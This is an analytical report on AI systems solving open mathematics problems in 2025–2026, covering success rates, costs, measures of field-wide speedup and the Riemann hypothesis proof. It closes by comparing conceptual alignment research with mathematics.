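In 2021, a neural network helped mathematicians find a relation between properties of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how a team at the AI company DeepMind trained the network to predict one invariant from others. If such predictions work on knots the network has never seen, the invariants are probably related, even if nobody knows how. The predictions gave mathematicians a reason to look for a relation, much as Macsyma's numbers had done for Odlyzko. The mathematicians then worked out the relation and proved it themselves.

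By 2025 AI could find the mathematical object itself if a program could score it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced that May, starts with a program that constructs a candidate object. A language model proposes changes to the program, a scorer rates what each new version constructs, and the best versions go into the next round. FunSearch, an earlier system that Chen and Jiang describe, also paired a language model with scoring code.

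One of AlphaEvolve's test problems asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12, but in 11 dimensions nobody knows. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. People chose the problem and wrote the code that scored each attempt, and checking the result took only arithmetic. This kind of search can raise the record, but it can't show that 594 balls won't fit, which would take a proof. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%.

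Language models learned to write proofs soon afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems had known answers. For open problems, hobbyists and companies turned to the questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in more than 1,000 papers.

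Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, had been collecting Erdős's questions on a website since 2023. Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who has no degree, began giving batches of these problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress when told that a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier.

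On Christmas morning Barreto posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had answered it in 1977. By 4 January the pair had solved another problem, number 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. A second AI tool, Aristotle, confirmed the proof's logic.

Price usually asks one chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy check it, and repeats this until the solution seems to work. He can't judge the result himself, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. He got a solution to problem 1196 this way. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, and Nature reported that the solution's strategy surprised specialists. Price picked the problem from Bloom's list and the model found the idea, but Terence Tao and other accomplished mathematicians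 co-wrote the paper that settled the problem.

OpenAI's best-known Erdős result needed similar help. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, using algebraic number theory in a way that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. A companion paper by nine mathematicians commented on the proof, confirmed that it was correct and gave a streamlined version.

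By October OpenAI was working on problems in bulk, giving an unreleased model about 4,000 of them and publishing 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts only 78 of the 372 as counterexamples, so the model did far more than search for counterexamples. It also reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI left much of the checking of the others to mathematicians.

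People still chose the problems at every stage. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that, after OpenAI's results in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said Astra, the model behind the results, "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, gives the example of a geologist asking for the average colour of a rock on Earth, a question that has an answer but probably not an interesting one.

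### How often attempts succeed

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has the cleanest design because it used problems that someone had solved privately but never published, so a model couldn't have seen the answers. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that AI solved around six to eight of the ten problems in the first round, early in 2026, but nobody graded the answers formally. For the second round, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade the work of four AI systems. They found at least one correct solution to seven of the ten problems.

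That 70% is the success rate of the four systems combined. If each tried every problem, the best of them may have solved from two to seven. The problems were also easier than open ones in an important way, because a person had already solved each of them. A list of open problems contains some that no existing method can solve.

Success rates on open problems are much lower. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to evaluate 700 conjectures marked as open in Bloom's collection. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved nine out of 353 open problems, all of which someone had already written in formal logic. Most Erdős problems are in areas that suit language models unusually well, such as number theory and combinatorics, so success rates may be even lower across mathematics as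 a whole.

In August OpenAI announced ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. One disproved a long-standing conjecture about when certain algebraic objects determine the groups they come from. Another gave new limits on how densely balls can fill space in high dimensions. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried, but Brown confirmed that it had tried others without success (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

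Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day. OpenAI had already removed the failures from that list, so the result doesn't show that Fable could solve half of all such problems. It does suggest that existing models could solve some open problems that nobody had tried them on.

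The October release gives the total number of problems, but its success rate depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved. For another 27% (about 100), the model solved special cases. For example, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes alone would be a special case, because it would leave infinitely many exponents open. The model made some other kind of progress on the remaining 10%.

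Of 4,000 problems, 234 were fully solved, a success rate of 5.9%. Including special cases raises the rate to 8.4%, and including every kind of progress raises it to 9.3%. For someone who needs a full solution, 5.9% is the relevant rate.

| Effort | Problems tried | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, round one | 10 | About 6 to 8, not formally graded | 60% to 80% |
| First Proof, round two | 10 | 7, by four systems combined | 70% |
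| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Undisclosed | 10 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2026: full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026: any progress | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

Mistakes in the October papers would change these rates only a little. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days, and Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Even if a tenth of the full solutions without a Lean proof were wrong, the rate would fall from 5.9% to about 5.5%.

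The choice of problems could matter much more. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), objects that OpenAI has not explained how it selected the problems. If OpenAI favoured problems that looked suitable for a model, the same model would do worse on a list that mathematicians drew up for their own purposes. The model might do better on such a list if OpenAI deliberately included hundreds of the hardest problems in mathematics.

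### What a success costs

In August OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes this to mean less than $2,000 for each result, but it could also mean $2,000 for all ten. Either way, the figure covers only the problems that the model solved.

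Someone deciding whether to fund work on open problems can't know in advance which ones a model will solve, so the budget has to cover failed attempts too. If an attempt costs c and a share p of attempts succeed, the cost per success is c/p. OpenAI's announcement is compatible with ten successes in 20 attempts or in 1,000. At $2,000 an attempt, each success would cost $4,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second.

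The October release allows a better estimate. Leech and colleagues guess that three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing costs very roughly between $100 and $1,000. Take $300, and assume that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. The calculation is then:

1. The 4,000 attempts cost 4,000 × $300 = $1.2 million.
2. Dividing by the 372 problems with any progress gives about $3,200 each.
3. Dividing by the 234 full solutions gives about $5,100 each.

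A full solution therefore costs 17 times as much as an attempt. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, that is $1,700 to $17,000, the range given at the start. The true figure could lie outside this range if failures cost much more or less than successes, since a model may stop early on a hopeless problem or spend its whole budget on it.

DeepMind's team tried 353 problems and solved nine, and reported a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars" for this May result. If that means $300 for each problem tried, each solution cost about $11,800, which is 39 times more than if it means $300 for each problem solved. The first reading seems more natural, but a forecaster who took the figure from a headline could easily use the second.

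None of these figures includes people's time. In August people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and someone has to check results that come without a Lean proof. Suppose a specialist needs two weeks to check each full solution. At the $2,000 a week used earlier for formalization, this adds $4,000 and brings the October estimate to about $9,100. Amdahl's law applies to money as well as time. If computing became ten times cheaper, the total would fall only to about $4,500, because the checking would still cost $4,000.

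The time it takes to check an AI-made discovery varies greatly. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial equations that had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result was public on a Sunday afternoon and other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. But Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, told Johnson that it often takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that an AI's proof is right, partly because models don't write the way mathematicians do.

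Even with two weeks of checking, $9,100 is less than five weeks of a mathematician's pay at the same rate, and many of these problems had been open for decades. But nobody gave mathematicians the same 4,000 problems and paid them to solve whichever they could, so these figures don't show that the model is hundreds of times more productive than a mathematician. The forecaster Nate Silver asked what mathematicians would have achieved with the same money and strong incentives. Mowshowitz guesses that the extra money would have helped little in the short term, because there are few good mathematicians and they already work hard on proofs.

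A few results can also cost far more than the average. OpenAI's September proof about fluid flow solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Even $2 million would be more than the total cost of all 4,000 attempts in the example above.

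The formula c/p gives the expected cost of a success when someone moves on to a new problem after each failure, not when they keep retrying the same one. A model might solve some problems almost every time and others never, so 17 attempts at the same problem could easily all fail. A better model, or a person with a good idea, may help more than another attempt.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, took several attempts. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If so, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about √x, apart from a factor that grows slowly.

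In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related problem but did not prove the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. In October OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie in the outermost quarter of the strip where they might occur. This limits the error to roughly x to the power 7/8, or about 10¹⁴ for x = 10¹⁶. The full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁸. OpenAI listed this proof as an exception to its usual three-hour procedure.

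Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement describing how he and Claude found it. He had been trying to combine two different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. He then guided the work to a situation where something similar might be possible for the hypothesis. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

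The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, (x − 1)² has the root 1 twice. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links. Alpöge says Claude made dozens of suggestions as surprising as this one.

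By Alpöge's own account, a person chose the problem and the general approach, and the model supplied many of the decisive ideas and much of the detail. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he had little reason to play down his own part in so famous a proof. His account also shows that this problem was not solved by the single-prompt method of October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasts the two methods and describes months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance.

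The final stretch took 41 days, according to Alpöge's timeline. It began on 6 October, building on a method that OpenAI, a rival company, published that day, and ended on 16 November. Its cost does not seem to be public.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. No paper explains it, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Checking that it was correct took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement already in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Understanding it will take far longer. Alpöge expects mathematicians will be able to simplify it enormously.

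The result was a surprise even after the October release. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected a solution around 2035, and Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had seen only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

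## Has mathematics as a whole sped up, and why do the measures disagree?

Measuring a field's speedup means counting its results, and the counts for 2026 disagree widely. Mathematicians posted about a fifth more papers in July than in March. In the six months to early December, the most-discussed open problems were solved at about 70 times the previous rate.

The measures disagree mostly because they count different things. AI systems can now solve many well-posed problems with almost no human work, which has greatly increased the number of solutions. But people still choose most of the problems, and they can't absorb the answers nearly as fast as AI systems produce them. Mathematics has sped up, but the 70-fold figure describes only one part of it.

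### The evidence up to August

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published on 14 August 2026, plots discoveries in mathematics, computer security and algorithm design over time. It looks for a change in slope around January 2026, when AI might first have had a visible effect. Because the method counts all discoveries, it includes the effect of AI help that nobody acknowledged, but it can't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

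METR concluded that mathematics had accelerated somewhat, but the evidence from solved problems was thin. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, has circulated since 2018. Mathematicians settled 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months after Green's last revision, three more were settled, counting the settled half of Problem 100 as a whole problem, and AI contributed to two of the three. That is 4.5 a year, about 2.4 times the old rate. But even at the old rate, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more being settled in eight months.

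Other lists showed even less. Stephen Smale's 18 problems for the twenty-first century had one AI-assisted solution, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. AI had solved none of the 78 questions about geometric algorithms in the Open Problems Project. Researchers had answered 13 of them by 2010 and only four since.

There are enough Erdős problems for a proper time series, but their solutions are hard to date. METR used the year of the paper that Thomas Bloom's website cites for each one, although Bloom warns against this. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" on the site in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of them had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. METR's series rises in 2026, as expected, but it also rises in 2024, when language models could prove very little, and METR has no good explanation for the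 earlier rise.

For algorithms, METR checked seven measures and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent jump. Another measure is the best proved exponent for how the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n. It fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, and people found every improvement.

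METR finds this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the record on all five optimization problems they tried. People may have spent less on AI in these areas, or the problems may suit language models less well. AI companies may also be keeping their improvements secret.

The sharpest rise was in reports of new security flaws, which grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Flaws that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Exploitation can lag by months or years, so the second figure may catch up. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that the value of discoveries rises as fast as their number.

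METR's assessment of mathematics soon became outdated. In August, METR listed six of the seven Millennium problems as open and called the list too sparse to show a trend. Over the next 14 weeks, AI helped settle two of those six, and OpenAI released its 372 families of results.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a later count that includes the autumn, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to 2 December, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

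Thirty-two in six months is 64 a year. The old rate was at most 31 in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year, so the new rate is at least 70 times the old one. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older study, gives a similar baseline. It followed conjectures named on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years. At that rate, about 0.7 of every 100 open problems would be resolved each year.

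The rise doesn't seem to come from AI singling out false conjectures. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The rise also doesn't depend entirely on ranking problems by mentions. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two is more important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release contained apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. However, such totals depend on what counts as a solution. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open but with special cases solved.

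The count still doesn't show that mathematics now moves 70 times faster, because the list is finite. At 64 a year, the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months, and the rate would then drop to zero even if mathematics were advancing faster than ever. AI is working through questions that mathematicians accumulated over many decades, and the count doesn't show that mathematicians are adding good new ones any faster.

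Some forecasts were more optimistic than even this rate supports. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who suggested in August that 99% of current questions might be solved by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely, since two thirds of the most-discussed problems were still open in December.

Famous open problems are also the easiest part of mathematics to delegate to AI. Someone has already stated each one precisely, so a model can start from a link to the problem, and a proof assistant can often check the result. This doesn't work for a vague suspicion that two subjects are related, or for one of Aaron Pixton's requests for "a good formula".

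Counting mentions is also a poor measure of importance. Papers mention the Riemann hypothesis partly because many theorems assume it, so a proof would make all of those theorems unconditional. They may mention another conjecture mainly because it is easy to state in an introduction.

How much a speedup in solving famous problems speeds up the whole field depends on how those problems combine with the rest of mathematics. Suppose that settling famous problems provided 5% of the value of the field's work, and that this part became 70 times faster while everything else stayed the same. If the extra solutions simply add to the total, the field speeds up by a factor of 4.5. If the other 95% is a strict bottleneck, Amdahl's law gives 1.05. The Cobb-Douglas assumption gives 1.24. The 5% is invented, but all three figures are far below 70.

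A solved problem may also be worth less than it used to be. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, writes that the theorem he ranks as his second best took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was finding the right definitions. One of them later became the key to his solution of a classical conjecture, and he became known for the solution rather than the definition. In the past, he argues, solving a big conjecture was good evidence that somebody had invented a useful concept, but an AI system can now produce the solution without the concept.

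If Bessis is right, the 32 problems solved in 2026 may have brought fewer new ideas than the smaller number solved over the previous 34 years. But he was writing in the spring, and some of the autumn's proofs impressed specialists with their ideas. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that two of OpenAI's October solutions were "deeply creative". Both use one of his techniques, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, and he considers the two problems about as far apart as possible. The model didn't invent the technique, but Sauer says mathematicians also tend to reuse the same few tricks.

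### More papers, and more AI in them

Counting papers avoids the problem of a finite list. Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a public website, before a journal accepts them. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted there between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and used a language model to search them for statements about AI use. Of these, 3,575 disclosed some use. In 1,712 of those, AI contributed to the mathematics itself, most often by constructing proofs. In the rest, AI helped only with things like wording, code or references.

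The share of papers with a mathematical contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. By subject, it ranged from 13% in metric geometry and 12% in combinatorics to about 2% in numerical analysis and partial differential equations. These figures measure how many authors used AI and disclosed it, so the tenfold rise doesn't imply that mathematical output grew tenfold.

Total output rose much less. Mathematicians posted 5,265 papers in March and 6,464 in July, a 23% increase that may be partly seasonal. The number of papers that disclosed no AI use also rose, by 10%.

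Combinatorics grew far more. According to METR, it had an average of 368 papers a month in 2025 and 743 in July 2026. At the 2025 rate, there would have been about 2,100 combinatorics papers in the period that Jin and colleagues studied. There were 3,382, about 1,300 more. Only 687 disclosed any use of AI. Even if none of those 687 would have existed without AI, nearly half of the excess is unexplained, and undisclosed use is the most likely reason.

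Jin and colleagues also found 717 entries for named open problems in papers where AI contributed to the mathematics, and classed 510 as fully resolved. The language model took these labels from the papers' descriptions of their results, and nobody checked the proofs as part of the study. Nearly three quarters of the problems with a known date were posed in 2000 or later, so many are much newer than the famous open problems.

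Some of this output is duplication, with several papers reporting the same advance. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes three groups that posted very similar proofs of one conjecture in probability at almost the same time. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found the result.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Rate in 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-discussed problems | At most 0.9 a year | 64 a year, from six months of data | At least 70 |
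| Green's 100 problems | 1.9 a year | 4.5 a year, to mid-August | 2.4 |
| Combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | 2.0 |
| All mathematics papers | 5,265 in March 2026 | 6,464 in July | 1.2 |

### Helping a mathematician and bypassing one

Even the lower ratios are hard to compare with the personal speedups of 1.15 and 1.5 that Pixton and dynomight report. Those speedups describe how much faster a person works with an assistant, whereas an autonomous system's results raise the field's output without making any mathematician faster.

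Suppose mathematicians together used to settle one famous problem a year, and AI assistance makes them all 1.5 times faster, so they now settle 1.5 a year. If a company's autonomous system settles another 62.5 a year, the field's total rises from 1 to 64, but the assistants account for only half a problem of that increase. A survey of mathematicians would correctly show a speedup of 1.5, and a count of solved problems would correctly show one of 64.

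*Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) shows how little a person may have to do when AI models work on open problems. Dave Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, pointed Claude to a list of open problems in his own subject, algebraic combinatorics, and asked which three were most suitable for an AI to attempt alone. He then gave those three to Claude and ChatGPT, with no mathematical guidance beyond the problem descriptions, and wrote variations on "Keep going!" whenever the models stopped. They struggled with the first problem but produced what look like solutions to the other two in a couple of hours each.

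Anderson puts "solved" in quotation marks because he has neither checked the arguments carefully nor had Lean check them. He compares his intellectual contribution to setting up the web pages that store the results. If the proofs are correct, his field has answers to two questions that experts thought worth publishing, but he understands those questions little better than before. He would have to read the papers, like anyone else, to learn why the answers are true.

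Bypassing can even make individual mathematicians less productive. Litt observes that some autonomous results have a "last mile" character, with AI finishing a problem soon after other people have done deep work on it. A mathematician who had spent months on the same final step loses that time, although the field gets the theorem sooner.

In practice, it is often hard to distinguish helping from bypassing. An assistant can also take over a whole stage of the work. Quanta Magazine reports that soon after the 2025 Olympiad, mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months. A mathematician's overall speedup stays low as long as most of the job consists of stages they can't hand over.

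### What remains slow

One of those stages is choosing the question, now that good problems are scarcer than proofs. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in September that people are mining the fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Anderson, too, calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Tao fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves.

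Such lists also give students and postdocs something to aim at. Someone who works on a problem for two years may develop methods more valuable than the answer. If AI produces the answer in an afternoon, those methods may never appear.

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that AI can help explore and evaluate new questions but can't decide what matters to people. He thinks deciding what matters will become a central part of a mathematician's job, because mathematicians can no longer treat a theorem's difficulty as a sign of its value. His argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't show that deciding has to be slow. A mathematician who uses AI to test 20 possible questions in a day might choose better and sooner.

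Checking is the stage most likely to get faster, because Lean can do much of it. Many mathematicians think people will always have to confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended, but Litt sees no reason why models shouldn't do this too. He is more worried that the formal proof and the written paper sometimes differ in ways a reader may not notice. The theorem is still reliable, but a reader who wants to reuse the proof's ideas can't be sure that the written argument works.

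Understanding the results takes longer. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. The standard method needs a number of steps proportional to n log n for n data points. Aaronson gives the new one as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, which saves less than one part in a trillion for a billion data points. The result matters because it shows that n log n is not a fundamental limit, and because the idea behind it might work elsewhere. Aaronson has no doubt that once mathematicians have understood the ideas in the 372 results, they could do many new things with them, some of them practical.

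If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each of the 372 results, understanding them all would take 744 weeks, or about 16 working years. Braverman puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000, so this would be only 0.2% of their combined time for one year.

But the work is hard to share out. Only a handful of people may know enough about a given problem to read its proof in two weeks, and some proofs would take far longer. Someone who read 50 pages a day, 230 days a year, would need almost 22 years to read the 250,000 pages of the written Riemann proof. Mathematicians also get little credit for such reading. Bessis jokes that in his profession definitions earn no points and explaining other people's work counts against you.

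In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* (cited from an unofficial transcript), Tao compares the change to the one in genetics, where sequencing made scarce data abundant. He says the ability to generate proofs has far outpaced the rest of mathematics. Biologists still had to work out what each gene does after sequencing became cheap, and mathematicians face a similar backlog when proofs are easy to generate.

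### Could mathematics stall?

Litt has described how progress could stop even if AI became far better than people at mathematics. He presented the scenario at a summit at OpenAI in August 2026, where participants took superhuman AI as their starting point. Litt is optimistic that mathematicians will adapt, and he meant the scenario to show what might happen if they don't, not to predict what will.

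Litt's scenario begins with trends he had already observed. Output was growing very quickly, and different groups were using similar models to solve the same problems. Fewer questions and answers were being posted on MathOverflow, a website where researchers answer one another's questions. Several colleagues had told him they would no longer discuss unfinished work.

In the scenario, universities in 2027 still reward people for papers and solved conjectures, even though both have become easy to produce. The best career strategy is to play "the slot machine for conjectures", letting a model choose a problem, solve it and check the answer. Someone can write several correct papers a day this way without learning anything, and hardly anyone, including the authors, reads them. In 2028, easy formalization repairs many errors in older work, but mathematicians have less and less contact with the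 ideas behind the theorems. From 2029, the models also invent theories and pose their own conjectures. People direct computing power towards questions they find interesting, and it is unclear who engages with the answers or trains the next generation.

This would look like a golden age on every measure in the table above. Litt calls it a stall because he, like William Thurston, thinks the goal of mathematics is human understanding. Someone who only wants to know which statements are true, or to use them in engineering, could reasonably say mathematics was going very well.

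The scenario also depends on universities continuing to reward papers that take almost no effort to produce. Academic institutions change slowly, so this could last several years. But if everybody can generate such papers, a long list of them no longer distinguishes job applicants, and hiring committees have good reason to judge applicants on something else.

Another objection is that AI can speed up understanding too. Aaronson allows that people may leave it to AI models to understand and apply the new ideas, though he would rather keep human understanding at the centre. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already an example of one new result leading quickly to the next. Alpöge and Claude evidently understood the method from OpenAI's October release well enough to build on it within weeks, long before most mathematicians could have absorbed it.

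AI might also help people understand more by looking for shorter proofs, working out examples or answering readers' questions at any hour. The evidence for this is weaker. Pixton finds that models explain papers badly, and Litt considers turning formal proofs back into readable mathematics costly and slow. Neither problem looks permanent, and people have only recently begun working seriously on them.

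One such effort is the Caltech Mathathon, which Kakaes describes. Caltech students planned a contest in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, and Anthropic agreed to provide $1 million in computing credits. About 2,000 people signed a letter against it, partly because they expected a flood of poor mathematics. After Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, the organisers changed the goal to finding better proofs of known results whose existing proofs are long and hard to follow, including one from 1963 that fills more than 250 pages. Under the revised schedule, teams will have 40 hours to work on the problems with AI. Some will then spend two months with mentors, revising and writing up what they found.

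## How far does conceptual alignment research resemble mathematics?

Every theorem in the revised Caltech contest has a precise statement and a proof that mathematicians accept, but conceptual alignment research often has neither. Some of it consists of theorems, and a strong AI prover can help with those directly. But somebody first has to decide which theorems would matter for a real AI system, and most of the evidence from mathematics concerns the work that comes after that decision.

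In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly check whether some measurement improved, as when a new training method raises a benchmark score. In normal science, they can test predictions or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think about the answer and argue over it. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have strong methods for checking it. Einstein's theory of relativity belongs there too, despite the conceptual leap it required, because physicists could check its equations and predictions.

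Conceptual alignment research is not mathematics on this definition, but some of it resembles mathematics more than the rest does. Carlsmith's examples of it include work on reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is full of theorems, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about alignment, which is an argument in prose.

### Five points of comparison

A mathematician can give an AI model the Riemann hypothesis in one line, but an alignment theorist who wants to know whether a future AI system will be an agent has to define "agent" first. One natural definition, a system that acts to get the highest possible score on some measure, includes a rock, because the measure could give full marks for lying still. A stricter definition has to exclude the rock without excluding people, who pursue their goals only some of the time. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that looks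 for mathematical definitions of ideas like agency and trust. Alex Altair, who works in the field, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that it is still working out "what mathematical objects are the right ones".

Answers are also harder to check. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Carlsmith suggests testing methods like this by keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then having physicists from other specialities try to reach those results with the model's help. Researchers have no known results against which to check whether a plan would keep a superhuman AI system safe. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps people find them, but the mistakes that matter may be of a kind nobody thought to plant.

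Conceptual alignment research has no answer key, or "verifiable signal" in Cotton-Barratt's words, so developers must rely on experts to grade it. Grading is usually easier than doing the research, but *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* warns that the advantage may be small. Its example is how confused people were in 2021 about the disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known researchers. Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research, which would turn part of it into work on raising a measurable score. But choosing what such a benchmark should reward is itself conceptual research.

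Inventing concepts is a larger part of conceptual alignment research than of most mathematics. Altair takes Alan Turing as the model for this work. Turing developed a theory of computation before anyone had built a modern computer, and once he had the right definition, people could prove theorems about computation without studying actual machines. In a long reply to Altair's essay, one reader objects that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and that we remember the few elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest. Another reader answers with a list of successes, including information theory and several of Galileo's concepts. The list shows that the approach can work, but neither reader counts how often it does, which a forecaster needs to know.

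Models also have less alignment research than mathematics to learn from. Carlsmith says automation could fail for lack of data, because the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. The oldest technical paper among his examples of conceptual research dates from 2016. Theorists can partly make up for this by borrowing from older fields such as logic, economics and philosophy.

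Finally, a plausible error can do far more damage in conceptual alignment research than in mathematics. Kempe's faulty proof of the four colour theorem was accepted for eleven years without harming anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that if the evidence for a new AI system's safety contains an error, a company could release a dangerous system before later research corrects the error.

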